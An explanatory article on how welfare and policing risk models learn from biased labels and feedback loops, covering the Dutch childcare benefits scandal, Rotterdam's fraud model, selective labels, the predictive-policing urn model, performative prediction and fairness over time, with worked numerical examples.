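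Enquiries reduce the savings, at least at first. Robodebt saved little in the end, because its two settlements could cost the government $660.5 million on top of the money it has repaid. The South African government has not yet faced a comparable bill. After approvals fell, the Treasury cut the grant's annual budget from R44 billion to R36 billion. A wrongful refusal saves the same R370 a month as a correct one, so the savings don't show how many eligible people SASSA turned away.

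## What happens when investigators' past decisions become the target?

A wrongful debt or refusal can do further harm years later if the agency trains a model on its closed files, because the model learns from the old finding as a true example of what to look for.

Investigators choose whom to examine, so the labeled files contain mostly people of the kinds they already suspected. They also decide what to record in each file. If their form offers only "fraud" and "no fraud", a mother who forgot to report that her son had moved out may get the same label as a man who hid a second job.

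For a person with characteristics x, the agency wants to know

P(fraud | x)

but its files can only teach a model to estimate

P(an investigator records fraud | x, and someone chose to investigate)

The two are equal only if investigators select people without regard to suspicion, record fraud accurately and correct their mistakes in the files. Two Dutch systems show what can happen when these conditions fail.

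### The Dutch childcare benefits model

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from 33.3 per cent for high-income families to 96 per cent for low-income families. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so parents may have to repay money even if they did nothing wrong.

In 2013, the Dutch benefits office started using a "risk classification model" to choose childcare benefit applications for manual checks. The most detailed account is *Belastingdienst/Toeslagen De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the country's data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), which investigated the model in 2020. The office trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The model scored each new application from 0 to 1 by comparing it with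 these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Each month, staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores.

The director of the office said the aim was to catch errors before they led to large repayments. But the target, "incorrect", covered both a typing error and an invented child. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the official who reviewed an application could label the parent a fraudster however small the error was. A model built to flag mistakes was therefore sending cases to people who could treat them as fraud.

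These officials could not see which indicators had produced a high score. Someone who doesn't know what looked wrong has to search the whole file and may find a small error unrelated to the reason for the check. If the office then added the file to its incorrect examples, the model would seem to have been right. Meanwhile, the office could hold back the family's payment and ask for more evidence. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer.

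The office regularly retrained the model on new examples that it supplied, and those examples determined how many points each indicator received. The data protection authority obtained eight scorecards from March 2016 to April 2019, each listing the indicators and points that came out of training. These records suggest that the model changed when the office retrained it, although Amnesty International describes a system that could change how it worked without programmers making the changes.

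One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being Dutch raised the score, although the director said it could not produce a high score by itself. The tax authority says it used this indicator from 2013, but the surviving training records begin in March 2016. It dropped the indicator in October 2018 because retraining showed that citizenship no longer helped to predict errors. The tax authority attributed this change partly to public information and a better application form. It had not first decided that using citizenship was wrong, so a different set of training examples might have kept the indicator in the model.

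The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. A foreign parent's right to the benefit depends on lawful residence, but the model did not use residence status. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. This is hard to accept, since a score that rises because someone isn't Dutch depends on nationality. Nextens reported that the tax authority was later fined 2.75 million euros for its privacy violations.

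### How small errors became large debts

The consequences of a check could be far out of proportion to the error. A missing signature on a childcare contract, or a late payment of the parent's share of the cost, was enough for the office to reclaim all the benefit it had paid and stop future payments.

The office also used the size of a debt as a proxy for intent. *Xenophobic Machines*, drawing on the 2020 parliamentary inquiry, reports that when officials had labelled parents as fraudsters, the office automatically added a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", if the parents owed more than 3,000 euros or had received more than 10,000 euros in a year. It did not check whether this was true. Parents with the second label could not repay in instalments.

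This rule was harder on poor families because they had received more. Suppose two families each spend 8,000 euros on childcare and forget the same signature, and an official labels both as fraudsters. At the highest and lowest rates of benefit, their debts are

8,000 × 0.96 = 7,680 euros

8,000 × 0.333 = 2,664 euros

Only the poorer family passes the 3,000-euro threshold, so the office records that the family acted deliberately or with gross negligence and demands the whole sum at once. Both families made the same mistake, and their records differ only because their incomes do.

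Managers had a reason to keep reclaiming money, because the tax authority had to show that its new methods against fraud paid for themselves. It did this by counting the money it recovered, whether from fraudsters or honest parents.

### How much of the harm came from the model?

The model probably caused only a small part of the scandal. The office demanded full repayment because it and the courts read the law as requiring it, so a parent with a missing signature faced the same debt whether a model, a tip or chance had led an official to the file. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this strict reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the office could consider whether a demand was proportionate.

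Officials also searched for fraud manually. A special team set up in 2013 looked for organised fraud, often at childcare agencies. In many of its cases, officials presumed, without supporting figures, that 80 per cent of the parents were guilty. Other searches were based on nationality. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, the office investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. In July 2013, an official requested monthly data on the nationality of every applicant to spot unusual increases. The data protection authority could not establish how often anyone ran this search because an employee had deleted the files.

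By a rough calculation, staff checking 100 applications a month would have reviewed 8,400 of the model's selections from 2013 to 2019. Even if each came from a different parent whom the office went on to treat wrongly, those parents would make up less than a fifth of the 43,753 whom the government has recognised as victims. The true share is likely to be much lower, since some selected applications really were wrong. *Xenophobic Machines* calls the model "a small but important" aspect of the scandal.

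The hunts may still have affected the model. If the office used files from the hunts as examples of incorrect applications, the model would have learned whom officials suspected, which could explain why citizenship raised the score. Newcomers may also have made honest mistakes more often on a difficult form, which would fit the tax authority's account that the effect faded as the form improved. Either way, the model would have scored foreign parents as riskier without any evidence that they were less honest.

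### Who has received redress

The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. According to the finance ministry's progress report (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*, 2026), 69,577 parents had applied for redress by the end of 2025. Each of the 43,753 recognised victims receives at least 30,000 euros, and the average award by then was about 40,400 euros. These figures include people whom the office treated too harshly in various ways, not only those it falsely accused of fraud.

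The office was looking for the government's mistakes, but its quick first check of claims missed about 14,740 of the victims, a third of the total. It recognised them only after a fuller assessment, in which staff had more time and information and parents could tell their own story.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. In September 2026, the foundation that handles many of these claims was settling about 300 a month but needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The government wants to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027, but an October letter to parliament, published as 1848.nl's *Versnellingsmaatregelen afhandeling bezwaar en aanvullende schade* (2026), says this goal is at risk.

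The government may also have to pay more to victims' children. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), says that on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of one victim. But according to press reports, the scheme may have paid some parents too much. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) responds to questions in parliament about those reports.

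### How journalists obtained Rotterdam's model

Journalists could run Rotterdam's welfare model themselves, so it is better documented than the childcare model, which is known mainly from official investigations. From 2017 to 2021, the city used the model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk. It investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements, while others had home visits in which investigators reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

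In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the system. It sent requests to governments across Europe, including dozens of cities, but only Rotterdam gave it the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. The file behind the charts turned out to contain the data itself, without names or other direct identifiers. The journalists decided to use the data for their analysis and delete it after publication.

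The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, neighbourhood, family relationships, money problems and about 20 measures of language. Some variables recorded caseworkers' opinions, including comments on a person's appearance. The model combined 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people using up to nine questions and corrected some of the errors of the trees before it.

### What Rotterdam's files taught the model

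Each person in the training data had a label of "yes fraud" or "no fraud". Welfare recipients must report changes in their living situation or finances, and the city said it wanted to find unreported changes quickly so that it could correct payments that were too high or too low. That aim is reasonable but broader than catching fraud. The label grouped people who had lied with people who had failed to report a change for some other reason.

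About half the people in the training data had the "yes" label, compared with about 21 per cent of those whom the city investigated at random. A score of 0.5 therefore did not mean that half of such people had broken a rule. If the only problem had been too many "yes" cases, the city could have corrected a score of 0.7 by adjusting its odds:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (0.21 / 0.79) ≈ 0.62

This gives a probability of about 38 per cent. The correction would not change the ranking, so the same people would be in the top 1,000.

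A more serious problem was how people had got into the files. Some came from random checks, others from anonymous tips or from investigations of a particular group, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Braun and colleagues point out that this mixture can create a false pattern. Suppose that men and women commit fraud equally often, and that tips lead to a finding of fraud in half of cases and group investigations in a tenth. If 800 of 1,000 women in the files came from tips and 200 from group investigations, 420 of them have a fraud label. If 200 of 1,000 men came from tips and 800 from group investigations, only 180 do. The model would learn that women are more than twice as risky, although the only difference is how the city chose whom to investigate.

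People under 27 were also underrepresented in the training data, making up 0.4 per cent of it (52 people) but about 7 per cent of the city's welfare recipients. Yet age affected the model's scores more than any other variable, and younger people got higher scores. Rotterdam retrained the model every year and included people the model had selected in the training data, so earlier scores could influence later ones.

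### The experiments with invented profiles

To isolate the effect of one trait, the journalists made two copies of the training data that differed only in that trait. For example, everyone was a man in one copy and a woman in the other. They ran both copies through the model and compared how many people scored above the high-risk threshold, which they set at the top 10 per cent of scores in the original data. They also changed several traits at once to create profiles based partly on people they had interviewed.

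| Profile given to everyone | Compared with | Chance of a high-risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Poor Dutch | Good Dutch | 2.2 times as high |
| Language requirement not passed | Passed 720 days ago | over 1.5 times |
| Woman | Man | 1.25 times |
| Mother with money problems | Man with the opposite traits | almost 3 times |
| Migrant mother | Single Dutch man | over 5 times |

Simply comparing real groups could be misleading. Parents were about 1.7 times as common in the high-risk group as in the data overall. But when the journalists changed everyone's record to show one child and left everything else the same, the share of high-risk scores was only 1.09 times the normal level. Most of the difference came from other traits that parents tend to have, such as a past relationship.

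Caseworkers' opinions could also bring the effect of language into the model. Caseworkers often judged people who had not met the language requirement unlikely to find work soon, and the model used that judgment as a separate input. Removing only the language variables would therefore have left some information about language in the model.

The experiments show how the model treated these traits, but not whether that treatment was accurate. The journalists did not have the fraud labels, so they could not check whether the model wrongly flagged migrant mothers more often than other people. Some of the invented people also had unlikely combinations of traits, such as being a pensioner with a small child, though tests on synthetic data gave mostly similar results.

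The city's own evaluation, which gives a better idea of the model's accuracy, found it 50 per cent better than random selection at predicting fraud. If this refers to the share of checks that found an irregularity, about 32 per cent of the people the model selected would have had one, compared with 21 per cent of the random sample. On this reading, the model did better than "essentially random guessing", which is what an expert who reviewed the results for the journalists called it. About two thirds of the people it selected would still have been wrongly flagged.

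### Why Rotterdam stopped

Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, external auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The city says its own tests also found bias that it could not remove, even after changing the selection of variables four times. The code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the highest scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

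Rotterdam accepted the journalists' general findings. It concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, although it said that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. It also said that no such model could be completely free of bias. At the time, it was working on a replacement that would be easier to explain, but declined to share the details.

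### Why uncontested errors stay in the files

Giving a model better input variables does not correct false labels in its training data. If an investigator wrongly records fraud, the finding is unlikely to change unless someone contests it. A person who lacks the money, time or language skills to do so stays in the files as a confirmed fraudster.

Unequal access to appeals can make two groups look different even if they behave the same way and investigators treat them the same. Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 people in each group, and 10 per cent of each group have committed fraud. Investigators catch all of them but also wrongly record fraud for 10 per cent of the honest people. Everyone who appeals against a false finding wins, and no guilty person wins an appeal. The only difference is that 80 per cent of the falsely accused people in group A appeal, compared with 20 per cent in group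 B.

| Per 1,000 people investigated | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 100 | 100 |
| Honest, but recorded as fraud | 90 | 90 |
| Cleared on appeal | 72 | 18 |
| Fraud labels left in the files | 118 | 172 |
| Share of these labels that are false | 15% | 42% |

If r is the true rate of fraud, f the share of honest people whom investigators wrongly record as fraudsters and a the share of those people who appeal, the rate in the files is

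r + (1 − r) × f × (1 − a)

This gives 11.8 per cent for group A and 17.2 per cent for group B, so group B looks almost one and a half times as dishonest. If a model can tell the groups apart, even indirectly, and has no other useful information, it will score members of group A at about 0.12 and members of group B at about 0.17. With a threshold of 0.15, the agency would investigate everyone in group B and nobody in group A.

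The usual tests would not reveal the mistake. If the agency compared the scores with its files, it would find fraud labels for 17 per cent of group B, just as the model predicted. Stricter rules widen the gap between the groups. If investigators began treating small mistakes as fraud and wrongly recorded 30 per cent of honest people as fraudsters, it would triple, from 5.4 to 16.2 percentage points.

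In real appeals, some guilty people win, perhaps because they have good lawyers, and their files are then wrongly labeled "no fraud". If these people are concentrated in the group that appeals more, the gap grows further. The numbers in the example are invented, but Michigan's review of unappealed fraud findings shows how many false ones can remain. A model trained on those files before the review would have learned from about 44,000 false labels.

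A successful appeal also has to correct the training data before a new model is built from it. The Dutch childcare office produced new scorecards about every three months in 2016, while some parents' disputes lasted for years. If the office used a disputed finding as a training example, several scorecards could have been built using it before the parent won. Parents also found it hard to contest a decision when the office refused to say what they had done wrong.

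The French benefits agency trains its model on random inspections, so investigators' suspicions don't determine who is in the files. Random inspection would not remove the gap in the example, because the agency there already investigates both groups equally. In *Automating Suspicion* (2026), Amnesty International objects to treating even random samples as ground truth and calls on states to ban risk profiling in social security. An agency that keeps using such a model could at least re-examine a random sample of uncontested findings and correct the labels before training on them.

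## How do a system's decisions distort the data it later learns from?

Even if an agency corrects every false label, it has no labels for people it never investigated. This is the selective labels problem, which also limited the IRS's audit records. A model trained on such records learns about the people the agency investigated in the past, and its scores then help the agency decide whom to investigate next.

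### Outcomes that nobody observes

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains the problem of selective labels with the usual example, bail. A court wants to predict whether a defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but someone who awaits trial in jail has no chance to do either. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) notes the same gap in child welfare, where staff learn some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only in the cases they investigate.

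The gap does harm mainly because judges don't release people at random. They look for signs of danger, some of which never enter a database. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. After hearing them speak, the judge detains 40 and releases 60. Twelve of those released miss their hearing, and 20 of those detained would have missed theirs. The rate of missed hearings in the files is therefore 12 / 60, or 20 per cent, while the rate for all 100 would have been 32 per cent. A model trained on these files would predict a 20 per cent risk for each defendant, so a court that released everyone with a predicted risk below 25 per cent would release all 100.

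Statisticians can try to correct this by giving extra weight to released people who resemble the detained ones. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs two assumptions to recover exact answers. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of person must have some chance of getting either decision. The judge in the example breaks the first assumption by using what the defendants say. A judge who detains everybody with a certain kind of record breaks the second, because no released person can stand in for the detained people.

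De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even if the database contains everything the judge knew. They propose filling in some of the missing labels using cases on which experts consistently agree. In simulations with selective labels, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) found that such a method beat the alternatives except in its known failure case. The method's obvious weakness is that experts may agree because they share a prejudice.

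### Patrols as draws from an urn

Selective labels are a bigger problem when a system's own choices produce the next round of data. Predictive policing, for example, uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then add to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) simplifies this to a model with one officer and two areas, A and B.

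In one model of predictive policing, an urn contains one ball for every past discovery of a crime, marked with the area where the crime was found. Each day the software draws a ball, sends the officer to that area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the software adds another ball for the same area. The model assumes that an officer who visits an area finds crime at its true rate, which is a favorable assumption about the police.

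Suppose a patrol has a 50 per cent chance of finding a crime in either area, and the urn starts with one ball for each. Here is one way the first five days could go:

| Day | Chance of patrolling A | Area drawn | Crime found? | A balls afterwards | B balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | A | No | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 67% | A | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 75% | B | No | 3 | 1 |
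| 5 | 75% | A | Yes | 4 | 1 |

On day 6, area A has an 80 per cent chance of getting the patrol, although the two areas are identical. Another run could just as easily have favoured B.

To see where this leads, let n_A and n_B be the numbers of balls and λ_A and λ_B the crime rates. On any day,

P(add an A ball) = n_A / (n_A + n_B) × λ_A

P(add a B ball) = n_B / (n_A + n_B) × λ_B

If the crime rates are equal, they cancel, and the next new ball belongs to A with probability n_A / (n_A + n_B), which is A's current share of the urn. On average, the share therefore stays where it is, with no tendency to move back towards one half.

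In the long run, A's share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the two starting counts. With one ball each, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If the urn starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's final share will usually lie between 50 and 70 per cent. So early luck decides the outcome when the starting record is short, but a long record keeps the share close to where it started.

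Now suppose a patrol finds crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. The odds that the next discovery comes from B are

(n_B × 0.11) / (n_A × 0.10) = 1.1 × n_B / n_A

These odds are always 10 per cent higher than B's current odds in the urn, so B's share tends to rise whatever the urn contains. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100 per cent with probability 1, which means that a one-point difference in crime eventually sends nearly all the patrols to B.

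B's share of the patrols can grow very slowly, though. If growth is treated as smooth, n_B rises roughly in proportion to n_A to the power 1.1. Starting from 100 balls each, it would take about 300,000 discoveries for B to reach even two thirds of the patrols. Larger differences in crime speed this up. A shorter memory does too, because recent discoveries then make up more of the record. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland with an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and gave every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing after each round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the patrols converged on the first area, which should have received 56.7 per cent of them.

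### Correcting the urn

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting this by ignoring some discoveries. When an officer finds a crime, the software counts it with a probability equal to the other area's share of patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to A, the software discards 90 per cent of the discoveries there and 10 per cent of those in B.

Let s be A's share. The probabilities become

P(count a discovery in A) = s × λ_A × (1 − s)

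P(count a discovery in B) = (1 − s) × λ_B × s

Both contain s(1 − s), so this factor cancels when one compares them. The next new ball belongs to A with probability λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B), however the software currently divides the patrols. For crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the effect looks like this:

| B's current share of patrols | B's share of new balls, uncorrected | B's share of new balls, corrected |
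|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% | 52.4% |
| 75% | 76.7% | 52.4% |
| 90% | 90.8% | 52.4% |

As corrected balls accumulate, they far outnumber the starting balls, and B's share of patrols settles at 52.4 per cent, which is also its share of crime (11 / 21).

This method discards data. If crime rates were equal and patrols were split 90–10, the software would count only 18 per cent of discoveries. It could instead count every discovery but give less weight to those from areas patrolled more often. Under either method, an area with very few patrols provides little evidence, which is one reason to choose some inspections at random.

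Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol, a commercial policing product, by filtering its input data. Over 300 simulated years, PredPol's predictions without filtering varied wildly between runs and did not settle at the correct split. With filtering, they stayed around the correct split but were very noisy. The simulated crimes came from estimates of drug use, so field tests would be needed to find out whether real patrols behave the same way.

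### What makes the urn run away

The takeover depends on patrols being the only source of data. Residents also report crimes, and Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for a mixture of the two. If reports match the true crime rates and have the same weight as discoveries, they reduce the takeover to a moderate error. With crime rates of 10 per cent in area A and 11 per cent in the other area, area A would settle at 46.4 per cent of patrols instead of the correct 47.6. If the other area's rate were 20 per cent, area A would settle at 26.8 per cent instead of 33.3. However, real reporting differs by area and type of crime, and Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction might not work in that case.

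The urn also counts discoveries without dividing them by visits. In the five-day example, the officer found three crimes in four visits to A and none in one visit to B. Recording visits as well as discoveries would show how little evidence there was about B, and enough visits to both areas would show that they were the same.

This matters for benefits agencies, because their files usually include inspections that found nothing. A model trained on such files estimates rates instead of adding up discoveries, so the takeover in the urn model need not happen. But an unlucky early sample can still lead the agency to stop inspecting a group. Suppose 20 per cent of people in each of two groups have an overpayment. The agency inspects ten people from each group, and from then on inspects only groups where more than 15 per cent of inspections have found an overpayment. Each group has a 38 per cent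 probability of producing at most one overpayment by chance. If that happens to one group, the agency stops inspecting it and never discovers its mistake. If the other group produces four, further inspections will bring its estimated rate down towards 20 per cent, but every new overpayment in the files will come from that group.

The rule for choosing where to look also matters. The urn model allocates patrols in proportion to past discoveries, so both areas keep getting some. A department that sent every patrol to the area with more recorded crime would do worse. If its records showed 51 discoveries in A and 49 in B, it would patrol only A from the first day, even if B had more crime. Systems that rank people and act only on the highest scores are closer to this rule than to the urn model.

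Finally, policing doesn't affect crime in the urn model. If patrols do deter crime, police will discover less of it in the area they patrol most, which will weaken the loop. The system's decisions then change the outcomes themselves as well as which ones anyone observes.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general theory of systems that alter what they predict. In its example, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

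Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), which depends on the model in use. The owner retrains by choosing the parameters with the lowest average loss, or penalty for error, on the data that the previous model produced:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_current)

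Retraining is certain to settle at a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three quantities are:

- Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- Strong convexity (γ) is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. In a steep valley the best model is easy to locate, while in a flat one a small change in the data can move it a long way.
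- Smoothness (β) limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.

Together they limit how much one change in the model can cause the next. If two models differ by a distance d, the data they produce differ by at most εd, and the models retrained on those data differ by at most (εβ / γ)d. If εβ / γ is 0.5, each retraining moves the model at most half as far as the one before, so the changes shrink toward zero.

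A simplified bank shows why a stable model need not be a good one. Suppose 10 per cent of its borrowers would default at the ordinary interest rate, and every extra point of predicted risk makes the loan dearer and adds half a point to the default rate:

actual default rate = 0.10 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

The bank first predicts 10 per cent and sees 15. It retrains, predicts 15 and sees 17.5, then predicts 17.5 and sees 18.75. The numbers approach 20 per cent, where the prediction is exactly right and retraining changes nothing. (With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so ε has to be below 1. Here it is 0.5.)

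Half of those defaults happen only because the bank predicted them. If it had predicted no defaults and charged no extra interest, 10 per cent of borrowers would have defaulted, and its average squared error would have been 0.10 instead of 0.16. The stable model has the lowest error possible on the data it creates, but another model could lead to data that it predicts with less error.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models lie close to the best one when sensitivity is low and the loss meets some further conditions. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model is the worst possible one. "Best" here also refers only to predicting the proxy, so a fraud score could stabilize as a very reliable detector of paperwork errors.

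If any of the three conditions fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the same three conditions. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that the limit on sensitivity is higher if the model causes only part of the change in the data. If it causes half, the limit doubles, but changes from outside can then move the stable point. An agency would struggle to check any of this, since it rarely knows how people would respond to a model it hasn't used.

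### When successful help hides a risk

The bank's prediction helped to make itself true, but a prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then seems to confirm the prediction. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange extra care that keeps the patient at home, and the prediction then looks wrong in the data even though it was useful.

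When a system's decisions change people's outcomes, a new model trained on those outcomes can classify high-risk people as low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes a score that warns doctors about a drug that increases the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and fewer of them need emergency care. A replacement model trained on the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes will then underestimate the drug's danger.

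Repeated updates can make the score swing up and down. Suppose a patient has a 60 per cent risk of admission without help. In one hospital, help increases gradually with the score, and the risk becomes 0.6 × (1 − score). In another, patients get help only if their score is at least 30 per cent, and help reduces their risk to 10 per cent. Each hospital retrains its score on the outcomes that the previous version produced:

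| Version of the score | Gradual help | Help only above a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (trained before anyone used a score) | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 24% | 10% |
| 3 | 46% | 60% |
| 4 | 33% | 10% |
| 5 | 40% | 60% |

The patient's underlying condition never changes. In the first hospital, the score approaches 37.5 per cent, the level at which it correctly predicts the patient's risk once its own effect on that risk is included. In the second, alternate versions of the model give the patient a score of 10 per cent, and each time the hospital withholds the help that had produced the low score.

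Liley and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that such a score can settle or end up alternating between two values, depending on how strongly the intervention responds to it. Even when it settles, it generally doesn't lead to the fewest bad outcomes that the available resources allow. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can lead to worse performance once the score is in use, so an organisation might reject an update for the wrong reason.

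A benefits agency could make the same mistake if its staff phoned people with high scores and helped them correct their forms before an overpayment built up. The next model would learn that those people rarely have overpayments. If the agency then stopped calling them, the errors would return.

### Why a fair model can become unfair in use

Decisions change outcomes, so they also change any measure of fairness that depends on outcomes. Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) demonstrate this in *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* with an invented model that predicts whether loan applicants will become homeowners. Without a loan, 30 per cent of low-income applicants become homeowners. A loan multiplies their odds by ten, which raises the figure to about 81 per cent.

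A model predicts that low-income loan applicants won't become homeowners. Before lenders use it, 30 per cent of these applicants get a loan in each of two groups, and about 45 per cent of all low-income applicants become homeowners. The prediction is therefore right 55 per cent of the time in both groups, so the model is fair by this measure. If lenders respond to the predictions by approving 90 per cent of low-income applicants in the poorer group, about 76 per cent of the low-income applicants in that group buy homes. The prediction is then right only 24 per cent of the time for them but still 55 per cent of the time for the other group, even though neither the model nor the population has changed.

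In this example, the measure got worse because the poorer group's prospects improved. A monitor that tracked only the gap in accuracy would flag this improvement as a problem. A measure that ignored outcomes, such as the share of each group that gets a positive prediction, would not change.

Mishler and Dalmasso recommend judging a model against what would have happened under a fixed decision, such as no loan. Among low-income applicants, the outcome rate without a loan stays at 30 per cent in both groups, however many loans lenders approve. But nobody can observe what borrowers would have done without their loans. This is the selective labels problem again, and the lender needs assumptions like those in the bail example to estimate the missing outcomes.

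### Delayed effects on borrowers

A rule that looks fair at the time of a decision can harm people later. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study a bank that lends to two groups, one with lower credit scores. A borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after a default.

Suppose repayment adds 50 points and default subtracts 100. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change is

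50p − 100(1 − p) = 150p − 100

A loan therefore helps on average if p is above two thirds. The bank risks more than the borrower, and needs p to be at least 80 per cent to make a profit. In the disadvantaged group, 20 of every 100 people have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 30 have a 70 per cent chance and 50 have a 40 per cent chance. If the bank lends to the safest people first, the group's average score changes as follows:

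| Loans per 100 people | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20 | +7.0 |
| 50 | +8.5 |
| 80 | −3.5 |

A bank interested only in profit makes 20 loans to a disadvantaged group. Moderate pressure to lend more would help the group, but having to match the other group's lending rate of 80 per cent would leave it worse off than if the bank had lent it nothing. Liu and colleagues call this rise and fall in how the group fares the outcome curve. They show that such overlending is most likely when the disadvantaged group is small, since the bank then finds it cheaper to lend more to that group than to cut lending to everyone else.

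Another rule gives people who would repay a loan the same chance of getting one in both groups. This rule can also help or harm the disadvantaged group, and it sometimes makes the bank lend less to that group than a bank seeking only profit would. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how reliably the group repays, because the bank was lending it too little to begin with. The model covers a single round of lending and assumes that a refusal doesn't affect a person's score, so it leaves out some of the harm of being turned down.

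*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules on the populations those rules produce. It identifies conditions under which a fairer rule that looked worse for the lender on the original data turns out to be at least as good for the lender and fairer for applicants. But if the lender measures its success by accuracy, its results can improve because applicants have become less able to repay. Somebody whom debt has reduced to a 5 per cent chance of repaying is easier to classify than somebody with a 50 per cent chance.

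### When people leave the data

People can also drop out of the data by choice. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services such as speech recognition, where users who get poor results are more likely to quit. The next model then has fewer examples from people like them and serves that group even worse.

In one of their examples, a service must choose one setting for everyone. One group's ideal setting is −1 and the other's is 1, and a user's dissatisfaction is the squared distance from their ideal. If the groups are equal in size, a setting of 0 minimises average dissatisfaction. If the first group grows to 55 per cent of users, the best setting becomes −0.1, and dissatisfaction is 0.81 in the first group and 1.21 in the second. If the share of users who stay is e^(−dissatisfaction), 44 per cent of the first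 group stay and 30 per cent of the second. Even if equal numbers of new users join both groups, a small imbalance grows by about 10 per cent each round.

The feedback loop amplifies the imbalance here because users leave quickly and any change that helps one group hurts the other. If users were more patient, or one setting could suit both groups, a small imbalance could fade.

Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a classifier that began with two groups of equal size and was similarly accurate for both. After 500 rounds of retraining, almost nobody from one of the groups remained in the data. A training method that gives extra weight to the users with the largest errors prevented this and kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80 per cent.

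They then collected feedback from 1,000 online workers who used autocomplete software to copy tweets. Among those who copied tweets in African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share willing to keep using the software from 70 to 85 per cent. Both measures fell slightly for tweets in standard American English. The researchers measured these reactions directly but only simulated how the groups would grow or shrink over time.

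The researchers consider their method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans or admissions. The model of people leaving a system also fits public services less well, because a claimant can't switch to another benefits office and a detainee can't leave. But some people might stop claiming after an agency wrongly refuses them. The agency's files would then contain fewer honest people like them, and its next model would have less evidence that such people are honest.

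## Have feedback loops been measured in real deployments?

A feedback loop in policing occurs when officers go where the software sends them, their presence changes the crime records, and the new records change later predictions. Researchers have studied each step, but none of the studies below follows all three through a working system long enough to detect a loop building up.

A simulation can use real records, but its results depend on assumptions about how officers behave. A before-and-after comparison uses what really happened, but other changes can look like an effect of the software. A randomised trial avoids that problem, so it is normally the best evidence of the three. When feedback loops are slow, though, the trial's length and what it compares matter as much as randomisation.

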